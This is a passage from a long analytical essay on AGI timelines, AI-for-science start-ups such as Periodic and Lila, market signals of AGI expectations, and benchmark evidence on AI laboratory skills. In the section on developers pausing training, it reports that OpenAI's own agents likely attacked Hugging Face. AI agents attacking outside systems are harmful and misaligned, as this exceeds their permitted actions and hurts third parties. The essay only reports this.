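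As of July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question is stricter. It requires a single system to pass an adversarial Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic capabilities, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026). The robotics condition brings the question close to the wide definition of AGI. It also matters for laboratories, since a system that meets it could presumably do a good deal of bench work.

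The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the date at 2050 if that happens. Together, these forecasts suggest about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in robotics can't explain the later date. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

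Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a model might train its successor from end to end within a year or two, though he expects this to happen first with a model behind the frontier. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. Clark's milestone could arrive years before AGI in that sense.

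In the worked example, these disagreements change the size of the laboratory's covariance but can't make it negative, because the laboratory and the portfolio are both worth most when AGI is early and least when it is late. An enthusiast might put the three probabilities at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes the covariance +5.5. A forecaster closer to the expert panel might choose 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, which makes it +1.9.

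The forecast determines whether an investment is a hedge only when the ranking is mixed. Suppose the laboratory is worth $2.5 billion if AGI is early, $3 billion in the middle outcome and $2 billion if AGI is late. Its covariance is +0.4 with the original probabilities but −0.3 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two investors who agree on every payoff could therefore disagree about whether the laboratory is a hedge, solely because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

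### AGI that is near but held back

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. But governments or developers could deliberately hold AGI back even when it is technically close. An investor in AI developers might then lose money despite being right about the technology.

Events in the summer of 2026 made this more than a theoretical possibility. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments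 for several weeks. In late September OpenAI went further, pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

These pauses were voluntary and are short compared with the working life of a laboratory. But they show that a developer may stop for reasons other than technical difficulty, so AGI may become feasible some time before anyone can use it.

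Adding this case to the invented example splits the early outcome in two. With probability 0.2, AGI arrives early and developers release it, and with probability 0.1, it is feasible early but held back for years. If it is held back, the portfolio is assumed to be worth $3 billion, because the developers can't sell what they could have built. The laboratory is assumed to be worth $4 billion, because it can use the models already on the market and has less competition for investors' money. The laboratory is then above its average value while the portfolio is below its average, so the laboratory offsets the loss in this outcome. Across all four outcomes, however, its covariance with the portfolio is still about +4.3. An investor might therefore buy the laboratory to hedge specifically against a long pause, but should not buy it to hedge against AGI being technically far off.

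The laboratory's $4 billion value depends on what a pause covers. OpenAI's September measure included tool use by its most capable models, and running instruments is tool use. A laboratory that rents such a model to direct its experiments might therefore have to stop when the developer does. If the laboratory were worth only $1 billion in this outcome, it would add to the investor's loss. Periodic, which adapts models with its own data, might be less exposed than a company that relies entirely on a rented model, if it could keep using the model it started from.

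The possibility that AGI will be deliberately delayed also complicates the sceptic's inference. A founder may believe that AGI is technically two years away, expect governments to hold it back until the late 2030s, and plan a laboratory for the decade in between. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this founder from someone who thinks the technology itself will take until then.

### What founding a company reveals

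Nobody can observe founders' forecasts directly, so the sceptic infers them from behaviour. Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds that a founder holds a belief are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour if the founder holds the belief divided by its probability if they don't.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI researcher is equally likely to have short or long AGI timelines, and that the chance of founding a laboratory company is 2% for those with short timelines and 1.5% for those with long ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.015, or 4/3. Learning that a researcher has founded such a company then raises the probability that they have short timelines from 50% to about 57%. Learning that a researcher has not founded one lowers it only to 49.9%.

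The sceptic would reverse the ratio. If long timelines make founding three times as likely, with 0.005 in place of 0.02, the probability of short timelines falls from 50% to 25%, which is meaningful evidence but far from certainty. To go from even odds to 90% confidence that a founder has long timelines, one would have to think that people with long timelines are nine times as likely to found a company as people with short ones. So large a ratio seems hard to justify, because researchers who expect AGI soon have reasons to stay at a large developer, but also have reasons to leave if they think AGI will need laboratories.

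Plentiful capital weakens the evidence further, because it makes both kinds of researcher more likely to start a company. When investors will put $300 million into a company with no product, its founding is mainly evidence that capital was available. If plentiful capital adds 0.03 to each of the two original probabilities, they become 0.05 and 0.045, and the 57% drops to about 53%.

The sixth founding adds much less evidence than the first about the belief all the founders share, because the foundings are not independent. Several of these companies raised money in the same boom, sometimes from the same investors, and their founders know one another's work. If the foundings were independent, six of them with a ratio of 4/3 each would give a combined ratio of about 5.6 and move even odds to 85%.

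A company's commitments could be better evidence of its founder's AGI forecast than the company's existence is. If a founder borrowed heavily against revenue expected in 2040, or designed every instrument to be operated by hand, it would be much less likely that the founder expected AGI soon. A contract that returned money to investors if AGI arrived before a certain date would be even stronger evidence. Periodic's launch statement, as Marginal Revolution reproduced it, contains no such commitments. One reason it gives for building laboratories is that a single experiment can produce gigabytes of new data, which would appeal to a founder with almost any forecast.

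### Founders, investors and employees

Founders stake the most on these companies, since they can't spread several years of their working life across thirty ventures as a fund spreads its money. Their choice is therefore more informative than an investor's, but it also reflects motives that have little to do with AGI. A senior researcher who leaves a large developer to found a company can choose the problem, own a large part of the result and get the credit, instead of being one of many working on the developer's priorities. Somebody leaving OpenAI may also still own shares in it. Those shares would pay well if AGI came early, and a science company offers useful work and an income if it doesn't.

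An investor can back a company while thinking it will probably fail. A $20 billion fund might put $100 million, or half of one per cent, into a laboratory company. If the fund sees a 1-in-20 chance of getting its money back fifty times over, the expected return is two and a half times the stake, even if it loses everything the other nineteen times. It might expect that success to come with early AGI, with late AGI, or through a sale to a larger company in three years. The fund may also own shares in AI developers, and then no single stake shows what it believes. To support its conclusion that investors in the start-ups do not believe in recursive self-improvement, FutureSearch would need evidence about the investors' whole portfolios.

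The reasons investors give in public don't show whether an investment is a hedge against late AGI either. Midha justified the investment in Periodic by citing the size of the industries it could serve, which he said spend trillions on research, and a strategy of solving one hard problem for a customer and then expanding. Neither reason depends on when AGI arrives.

Employees are usually choosing between two jobs, and they compare salaries, shares, colleagues and what they will learn. At Periodic, Midha writes, physicists hold weekly sessions in which they teach language models to reason about quantum mechanics, and machine-learning researchers learn the physics. A researcher bored with chatbots might take the job for that alone. Someone who expects AGI within two years might care less about shares that take four years to vest, so an employee's willingness to take much of their pay in shares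 could be slight evidence that they expect AGI later. But they may also expect the shares to rise when AGI arrives.

### Reading expectations from markets

Economists have tried a related inference on a far larger scale, using interest rates to work out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this expectation should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or if they expect to die before then. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

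The textbook version of the argument is the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience (which rises if they expect to die sooner), g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 11% a year would add 18 percentage points to the interest rate. The three economists find that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates, both in data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries.

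Rates in 2023 were far below such levels. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) took the first view, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6%. Its other argument bears directly on science companies. If investors expected AGI, the prices of assets that complement it should rise relative to the prices of assets it would replace, and the paper found little sign of that in 2023. Chen's study, by contrast, starts from the extraordinary valuations of AI shares today.

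More recent work has made interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen if investors took the releases as a sign of faster growth to come.

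The two economists then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI had moved closer afterwards, as it had for 17 of them, or further away, as it had for 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. Because a pattern in only 30 events could easily be due to chance, they compared the results with those for thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates and, separately, shifted the bond yield series in time. After they corrected for the number of bonds examined, the decline around the 17 releases was statistically significant in three of their four main tests.

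So investors seem to react to AI progress, but it is unclear what they conclude from it. In a simple model, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi call these effects large and discuss other explanations. AI's gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy bonds, or might make the US government a safer borrower. The follow-up study *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of models that anyone can download, which is a further puzzle.

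Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, questions the prediction that expecting AGI soon raises interest rates. In his model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, AI that automates most human labour lifts growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The Ramsey rule gives almost the opposite result because it treats the whole economy as one person. In Maresca's model, the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the people who gain from the growth. If he is right, low rates in 2023 were poor evidence that investors expected AGI to be late.

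An earlier paper of his, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), also gives a reason to be careful with investment figures. If control of future AI labour goes to whoever is richest when it arrives, everybody has a reason to save and invest more than their rivals, even though their shares end up the same. Heavy investment in AI could reflect this competition and overstate how likely investors think AGI is. *What Indicators Should We Watch* treats continued growth in data-centre spending as a sign of the large developers' "internal confidence". It probably is, but a developer that is only half convinced might spend as much for fear of being left behind. The same fear could lead a fund to invest in Periodic or Lila.

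Chow and colleagues point out that share prices are more ambiguous than bond yields. Faster growth raises a company's future profits, but the higher interest rates they expect to come with it make those profits worth less today. Still, the method Andrews and Farboodi used on bonds could in principle test the worked example. Schrödinger, the simulation-software company, is listed, so an economist could check whether its shares fall when a new model brings Metaculus's date closer, as the invented software firm's should. The effect might be too small to see, since Nvidia's shares showed no clear movement around the 30 releases. Periodic can't be tested this way because its published valuations are months apart, with a lot of other news in between.

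## Whether an AI that can do science must be general

Science covers so much ground that an AI able to do it might seem able to do anything. This is the first premise of the case that science companies lead towards AGI. Written out as an argument, it has three steps:

1. Doing science takes the ability to choose problems, form hypotheses, design tests, handle instruments, analyse data and persuade other people of the results.
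2. Together, these tasks draw on nearly every intellectual ability that people have.
3. An AI that can do science therefore has nearly every intellectual ability, which makes it AGI.

The second step is more plausible than it may look. Choosing a problem requires some sense of what other people need and what the budget will cover, and persuading a reviewer requires some idea of what the reviewer doubts. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) observes that scientists work within economic, legal and social constraints as well as physical ones. It also suggests that generating new hypotheses might be easy compared with quickly working out, in imagination, what would happen if one were true, which requires something like a model of the world.

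The argument goes wrong because "can do science" changes meaning between the first step and the third. The first step describes science as a whole, but a company needs only an AI that does some useful science. For a company that wants a better battery material, a much narrower ability may be enough for each of the six tasks.

| Task | The full ability | What a battery company could manage with |
|---|---|---|
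| Choosing problems | Decide that batteries deserve ten years of work | A customer names the material it wants |
| Forming hypotheses | Explain why some crystals conduct lithium | Rank a million candidate crystals |
| Designing tests | Invent a measurement for an unknown effect | Pick the next recipe from a fixed menu |
| Handling instruments | Improvise with unfamiliar equipment | Run one robot, or leave the work to technicians |
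| Analysing data | Recognise that an odd reading is a discovery | Match a diffraction pattern to a structure, as Periodic Neon does |
| Persuading others | Win over sceptical reviewers and funders | Hand over a sample that works |

An AI with all the abilities in the middle column, in every field, would be AGI or very close to it. That is almost true by definition and doesn't help much in judging a company that makes alloys. A company could make a lot of money from an AI that had only the abilities in the right-hand column, even if the AI couldn't write a decent letter.

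The difficult case between these two is an AI that could do all the intellectual work of research in one field, such as solid-state chemistry. A person who could do that would have general intelligence, because someone who can plan a year of experiments can also learn to run a budget or argue a case in court. These abilities may not come together in AI systems as they do in people, so the first premise depends on the empirical question of how far an AI that becomes good at one kind of science also becomes good at other things.

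Some descriptions of science set a higher bar than AGI. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of Maxwell's equations, which implied waves that nobody had detected and so led to radio. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted every measurement perfectly without discovering radio. Ken Stanley, who works on open-endedness at Lila, also distinguishes solving problems from being creative, and Latent Space describes machine creativity as unsolved. But most human scientists never replace a theoretical framework, so an AI that matched skilled people at everything would still be AGI even if none of its copies ever replaced one.

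### Success without general ability

The best-known scientific successes of AI come from specialised predictors. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. The related sequences help partly because two positions in the chain that tend to change together over the course of evolution often touch in the folded protein.

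Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the science programme at Google DeepMind, explains in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that protein structure prediction suited AI because it had a vast number of possible structures to search, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of data from decades of experiments. CASP, a recurring contest for structure prediction, let researchers compare their methods by the same standard. The first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough to be useful to scientists. The team redesigned it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted structures to the accuracy of individual atoms. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

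People had already decided that protein folding mattered, worked out how to measure success and obtained the data, so AlphaFold could succeed without being able to do any of those things. It can't use what it learned about proteins to answer a question about anything else. DeepMind's researchers saw that it could help predict whether swapping one amino acid for another is likely to cause disease, and they adapted it into a second system, AlphaMissense, to do so.

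GNoME, the crystal-prediction system that Cubuk led before he co-founded Periodic, is similar. It estimates whether a possible arrangement of atoms would form a stable crystal. Its training data began with about 20,000 stable materials known from experiments and 28,000 from conventional computation. Its developers then used density functional theory, an established method of approximate quantum calculation, to check the candidates GNoME proposed, and added the results to the training data. The 380,000 candidates it marked as stable include 52,000 layered compounds resembling graphene and more than 500 possible lithium-ion conductors, about 25 times as many as researchers had previously reported.

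DeepMind estimated that GNoME's predictions amounted to 800 years of scientific progress. This overstates GNoME's achievement, because it counts predicted materials rather than finished ones. Even so, its list of about 500 possible battery materials is useful, and GNoME produced it without being able to read text.

A defender of the first premise can reply that AlphaFold and GNoME are instruments scientists use and don't do science themselves. That is a reasonable definition of doing science, but it protects the premise by excluding much of what AI-for-science companies make, including the software Radical AI uses to screen compositions. The premise then applies only to companies trying to build an AI scientist, such as Periodic and Lila.

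### Scientists and simulators

In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Melissa Du calls language models that reason about research "scientists" and specialised predictors such as AlphaFold and GNoME "simulators". GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, is also a simulator, and it makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The two kinds of system need different data and specialists, and often a different design. GraphCast, for example, doesn't use the transformer architecture that ChatGPT uses.

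Du's main claim is that a better scientist does not automatically give you a better simulator. Although everything consists of atoms, the calculations needed to derive chemistry and biology from physics become too large in practice, even for a very clever reasoner. Computers can solve the full quantum equations for only tens of atoms. Density functional theory can handle hundreds, and cruder rules for the forces between atoms can handle millions. A single human cell contains roughly 10 billion protein molecules.

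You can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure without following any of its molecules. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a cell, where proteins interact in at least 130,000 different ways and one particular interaction may decide whether the cell becomes cancerous. So a model has to learn from measurements, and intelligence can't replace measurements that nobody has made. Du notes that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials.

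General ability and the ability to simulate can exist separately. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without having general ability. An AI could also meet the narrow definition of AGI and be unable to predict a protein's structure unaided, because skilled people can't do that either. Like them, it could use AlphaFold. If a working "AI that can do science" turns out to be a language model with several simulators and a laboratory, most of its generality will come from the language model, and the science company may have contributed only the other parts.

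The Latent Space reader who expected science models to become trivial was in effect predicting that a good enough AI scientist would build the simulators itself. Du replied that simulators need data that takes years to generate and infrastructure that doesn't exist yet. This is convincing for biology but less so for materials, where, as Du says, training data comes largely from density functional theory calculations, which a computer can run without a laboratory. An AI that arrived in 2030 might build a good crystal predictor from existing data in weeks but wait years for data on how drugs act in people.

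OpenAI has started to test both possibilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two of its internal evaluations. In Bio-Probe, a general model reads about a biology experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis, so the scientist is in effect acting as a simulator. The 21 experiments come from seven academics and are unpublished, so the model can't have read the answers. With so few experiments, one more correct prediction changes the success rate by almost five percentage points. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent and program a new method for predicting properties such as protein stability and enzyme function. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen and grades its novelty separately. A model that did very well on EUREKA-Bench would undermine Du's distinction wherever the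 data already exists.

### How broad the general models are

Only language models can provide evidence about generality, since the specialised predictors are not general. In *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote 100 short-answer questions. Scientists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote 60 research problems, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. Another model marked the research answers out of ten, with credit for intermediate steps, and an answer needed seven points to pass.

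GPT-5.2, the best model overall, answered 77% of the olympiad questions correctly and passed 25% of the research problems. Using more computation while answering raised its scores to these levels from 67.5% and 18%. Results were broadly similar across the three sciences, although models did best in chemistry. This gives some support to the first premise, because one general system had learned both physics and biology without anyone building a separate model for each.

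The gap between 77% and 25% suggests that breadth is easier for short, self-contained problems than for research. The models' distance from human level is less clear, because Wang and colleagues did not give the questions to people. A biologist would presumably fail most of the physics problems, so a model that passed a quarter of the problems in all three subjects might have broader ability than any living scientist, though less depth than a specialist in each subject. The questions were also text-only and came with a defined task. Because they did not require a model to choose a research direction or do laboratory work, they cover only about half of the six abilities in the original argument.

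These scores are also old for this field. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and the tables OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 include other science tests but not FrontierScience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores on those tests for both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table below, the last column shows Astra's gain as a share of the gap between Sol's score and 100%.

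| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult multiple-choice science | 94.6% | 96.0% | 26% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
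| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

Astra was much better than Sol at mathematics and at running scientific software, but hardly better at the life sciences. If scientific ability were a single thing, we would expect these scores to rise together. The comparison has weaknesses, since OpenAI ran the tests and MedChemBench is its own internal test. Flawed questions or strict marking can also keep even a perfect scientist well below 100%, but that ceiling would have to be very close to 60% to explain the LifeSciBench result.

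A later OpenAI model, released in November 2026, fits the same pattern. SecureBio, an independent organisation, tested it for biological knowledge that someone could misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

Different developers' models also have different strengths. On the same FrontierMath set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, about 24 percentage points below Astra. But on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many academic subjects, Opus 5 scored six points higher than Astra when both could use tools. So a model that is better at the hardest mathematics isn't necessarily better across academic subjects.

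### From mathematics to the laboratory sciences

General models have come closer to doing whole pieces of research in mathematics than in any other field. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 span far more areas of mathematics than any one mathematician could cover. One extends the region known to contain no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Another contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems, for a special class of geometric objects.

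When the results appeared, it was not settled how many were correct. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), many of the manuscripts come with machine-checkable proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and no program can establish that a theorem was worth proving. The collection is therefore good evidence that the model can prove a broad range of theorems, but weaker evidence that it can judge which ones matter.

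Individual results are easier to assess. For over a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that reduces it to 186. In theoretical physics, a 15 November 2026 item on OpenAI's *Science* page describes a candidate way to define the Standard Model, the theory of known particles and forces, on a grid of points. Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof.

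That is a real transfer from one science to another, but in both cases the work consisted of proving things. There is less evidence of transfer to sciences whose answers depend on facts that nobody can deduce. In September 2025, Periodic's investor Midha called AI models "terrible" at physics and chemistry despite their strength in mathematics and code. The models have since improved, but Astra's scores a year later show the same imbalance, at least between mathematics and the life sciences. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) separately tested how well AI agents choose the next laboratory experiment, and found that the best agents met only about 41% of the marking criteria.

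None of this measures transfer directly. To do that, a developer could train one of two copies of the same model on extra mathematics, then compare them on chemistry and biology. To test transfer from science to other work, it could train one copy on experimental results and compare the two on law, planning or conversation. Comparing Sol with Astra can't replace these experiments, because OpenAI changed the pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment training at the same time. Astra's mathematics may have improved more than its biology because mathematics doesn't transfer, or because OpenAI trained it more heavily on mathematics.

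The reverse test, whether training on furnace data makes a language model better at reasoning in general, matters more for the claim that companies like Periodic help to build AGI. If such training does help, a materials company could contribute to AGI while aiming only at superconductors. AlphaFold provides no evidence either way, because a system that can output only protein structures cannot show general ability. Periodic starts from a general model, so it could run this test. A positive result would support the first premise much better than the breadth of science does.

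### Tools instead of AGI

If useful science doesn't require general ability, society might get the science without AGI. Anthony Aguirre argues for this in *Keep the Future Human*, which opposes the race to build AGI and recommends "Tool AI" instead. His medical examples include Tempus Labs, which looks for biological markers to guide cancer treatment, Atomwise, which predicts how molecules will interact, and Aidoc, which helps radiologists read scans. The host of The Cognitive Revolution makes a related case for superintelligence confined to a single domain. On this view, a science company could be an alternative to AGI, and it would be wrong to count it as a hedge or a contribution.

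AlphaFold is the best argument for narrow tools. In *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Philipp Dubach calculates that training AlphaFold 2 took 128 of Google's chips about 11 days, which would cost roughly $1 million at public prices. He puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. Dubach also quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who says that given the choice he would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold". Hassabis still wanted to reach AGI, but more carefully, even if that took one or two decades longer.

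AlphaFold's low price is misleading because it excludes the cost of the data. Kohli says that finding one protein's structure in a laboratory can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If 100,000 structures had cost only $100,000 each, the total would be $10 billion, ten thousand times the cost of the training run. Few other problems already have a comparable archive. Someone who wants many more tools like AlphaFold therefore has a good reason to support autonomous laboratories, which could produce the data, but doesn't need to support the development of general agents.

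Dubach considers the objection that chatbots have supported science by financing data centres, attracting engineers to the field and helping to justify DeepMind's budget. He thinks these benefits are small, because most of the new computing capacity serves chatbot users and building chatbots takes different skills from chemistry. His argument is persuasive for AlphaFold, which DeepMind built before ChatGPT existed, but less so for AI scientists, which are built on the language models that the commercial race produced.

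A more serious difficulty for the tools-only position is that a fast tool creates work for its users. GNoME gave researchers 380,000 candidate crystals. At 25 a day, the rate Radical AI reports for alloys, one laboratory would need about 42 years to make them all. Somebody has to decide which ones to try, and that takes knowledge of chemistry, costs, customers and earlier failures. Human experts can make these choices, as they did with AlphaFold's predictions, but they are slower and more expensive than the tool. A company therefore has a strong incentive to give the choice to a general agent.

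Google's plans have moved towards more general systems. Under Kohli, DeepMind's science programme picked "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose solution would open up many others, and built a specialised system for each. His 2026 essay describes a shift towards open-ended agents that generate hypotheses themselves. He also values AI's ability to combine fields that no single person has mastered, such as genomics and high-energy physics, which a system limited to one field could not do. DeepMind has the best record in specialised tools, yet it has not concluded that they are enough. Google also sells general models, which gives it a commercial reason to think specialised tools are insufficient, and Kohli still describes current AI as a tool for scientists to use.

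The agents use the specialised systems rather than replace them. An agent can read the literature, decide that a protein's structure matters and run AlphaFold to get it, while AlphaFold stays as narrow as it was. Anyone who wants the tools without AGI would therefore have to limit the agent, for instance by restricting the range of subjects it covers and how long it may work without a person's approval. Those limits would affect Lila's plan for a fully automated scientific method far more than they would a company that sells predictions about alloys.

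## Whether experimental science is one of the last abilities AI lacks

The argument's second premise is that mastery of real-world science is among the last things AI needs to become AGI. This is true only if AI is still weak at experimental science and AGI requires that skill. Either condition could fail without the other. For example, an AI that is very bad at laboratory work might still take over nearly all intellectual work, in which case its weakness wouldn't delay AGI.

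Experimental science also involves several skills, and AI's record varies a lot from one to the next. Suppose a chemist suspects that replacing some of the calcium in a ceramic with strontium will make it a better conductor. She has to choose which mixtures to try, make them, interpret the instrument readings to identify what she made, and revise her hypothesis if the evidence contradicts it. She then has to judge whether the result is worth anyone's attention.

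### Proposing ideas and choosing experiments

AI does best at the start of research, when scientists choose what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist, Google's agent for generating hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. But five drugs is a tiny sample, and Google chose the example.

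*MoLRSI* (2026) presents an agent for molecular discovery that selected 107 compounds to test against a common bacterium. Of these, 17 (15.9%) stopped the bacterium's growth at the required concentration. In a separate study, experts selected 241 compounds, and 21 (8.7%) met the same threshold. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 10–24% and 6–13%), and the two studies may have used different laboratory protocols. The agent was probably no worse than the experts at selecting compounds, but this comparison isn't enough to show that it was better.

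Picking a good list of experiments once is easier than choosing each experiment based on the last one's results. Owkin, a company that develops AI for drug discovery, reports a test of the harder task in *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026). AI agents searched for genes that change a cell's observable traits when switched off. Guided by results from earlier rounds, they found nearly three times as many such genes as random selection did (166–185% more). Random selection is a weak baseline, since a competent biologist would beat it too.

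Agents don't always experiment when they can. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), agents look for drug targets in a simulated biobank, a collection of health and genetic data. They requested an experiment in only 145 of the 360 runs that gave them a simulated budget for experiments. The stronger models experimented much more. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for a third of these runs but received 316 of the 413 experiments, or about 2.6 per run, compared with 0.4 for the other models.

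Even a weaker model could use the results sensibly. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 spent $1.2 million of its simulated budget to reduce the activity of three candidate genes. It kept the two that responded well and dropped the one that had no effect. But on the LabBench test discussed earlier, even the best agents often chose their experiments badly.

### Working at the bench

The best evidence on whether AI can supply practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled a complex virology procedure. One group had help from language models, and the other had only the internet.

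Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it finished the whole procedure, a difference of about one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped a fair amount or slightly hindered.

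The trial tested AI as a coach, not whether it could run the laboratory itself, but its low completion rates suggest that good written advice is a poor substitute for practice. Google DeepMind's researchers make a similar point about tacit knowledge, the know-how that lets a scientist get a difficult cell line to grow. Language models learn from papers and textbooks, which mostly leave it out. Scientists can now write some of this knowledge down for agents as "skills", usually short text files of instructions, but only the part they can put into words.

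A laboratory can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing work that needs little craft, as Periodic has done with powder synthesis. Elsewhere, people still do the bench work, even in projects built around agents. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents worked on aptamers, which are short strands of genetic material that bind to a chosen target, but five of the human authors designed and ran the binding experiments.

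### Reading the instruments

The chemist will probably use X-ray diffraction to find out what she has made. Planes of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d the spacing between the planes and θ the angle of the beam to them. The result is a chart of peaks. Crystallographers label each set of planes with whole numbers called Miller indices, and a single peak may come from several sets.

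*CrystalXRD-Bench* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) gave seven models 250 such charts and asked which sets of planes contributed to the tallest peak. The models also received each crystal's chemical formula and a file describing its structure. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 37.6% exactly right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 10.0%, partly because the scoring program couldn't read 35 of its answers and counted them as wrong.

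These scores make the models look weaker than they are. A standard program can compute the correct answer from the structure file every time, so a model that could run the program should do very well. Xu and colleagues required an exact match, so equivalent labels in highly symmetrical crystals got no credit. They also had no scores from human experts, few of whom would attempt the calculation in their heads.

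In other respects, the benchmark is easier than laboratory work. The charts were simulated and lacked the noise and impurities of real samples. A chemist with a new sample also doesn't have a file describing its structure, because the structure is what she is trying to find. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models from early 2026 are unreliable at reading charts and calculating on their own, but weak evidence about what an agent with the right software could do.

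*Reasoning in the loop* (2026) describes a more encouraging case from an antibody project. An agent examined every raw curve from the instruments that measured how two antibody designs respond to heat, compared several models of what was happening, and recorded its predictions in advance. This took days, where a human researcher would have needed weeks. However, the agent did so only after someone prompted it. It could evidently read the curves, but it hadn't suspected that the summary figures might obscure something.

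Simpler reading errors are becoming rare. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Haiku 4.5 misread the format of experimental results in half of its 18 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 39, and Opus 5 in none of 39.

### Changing one's mind

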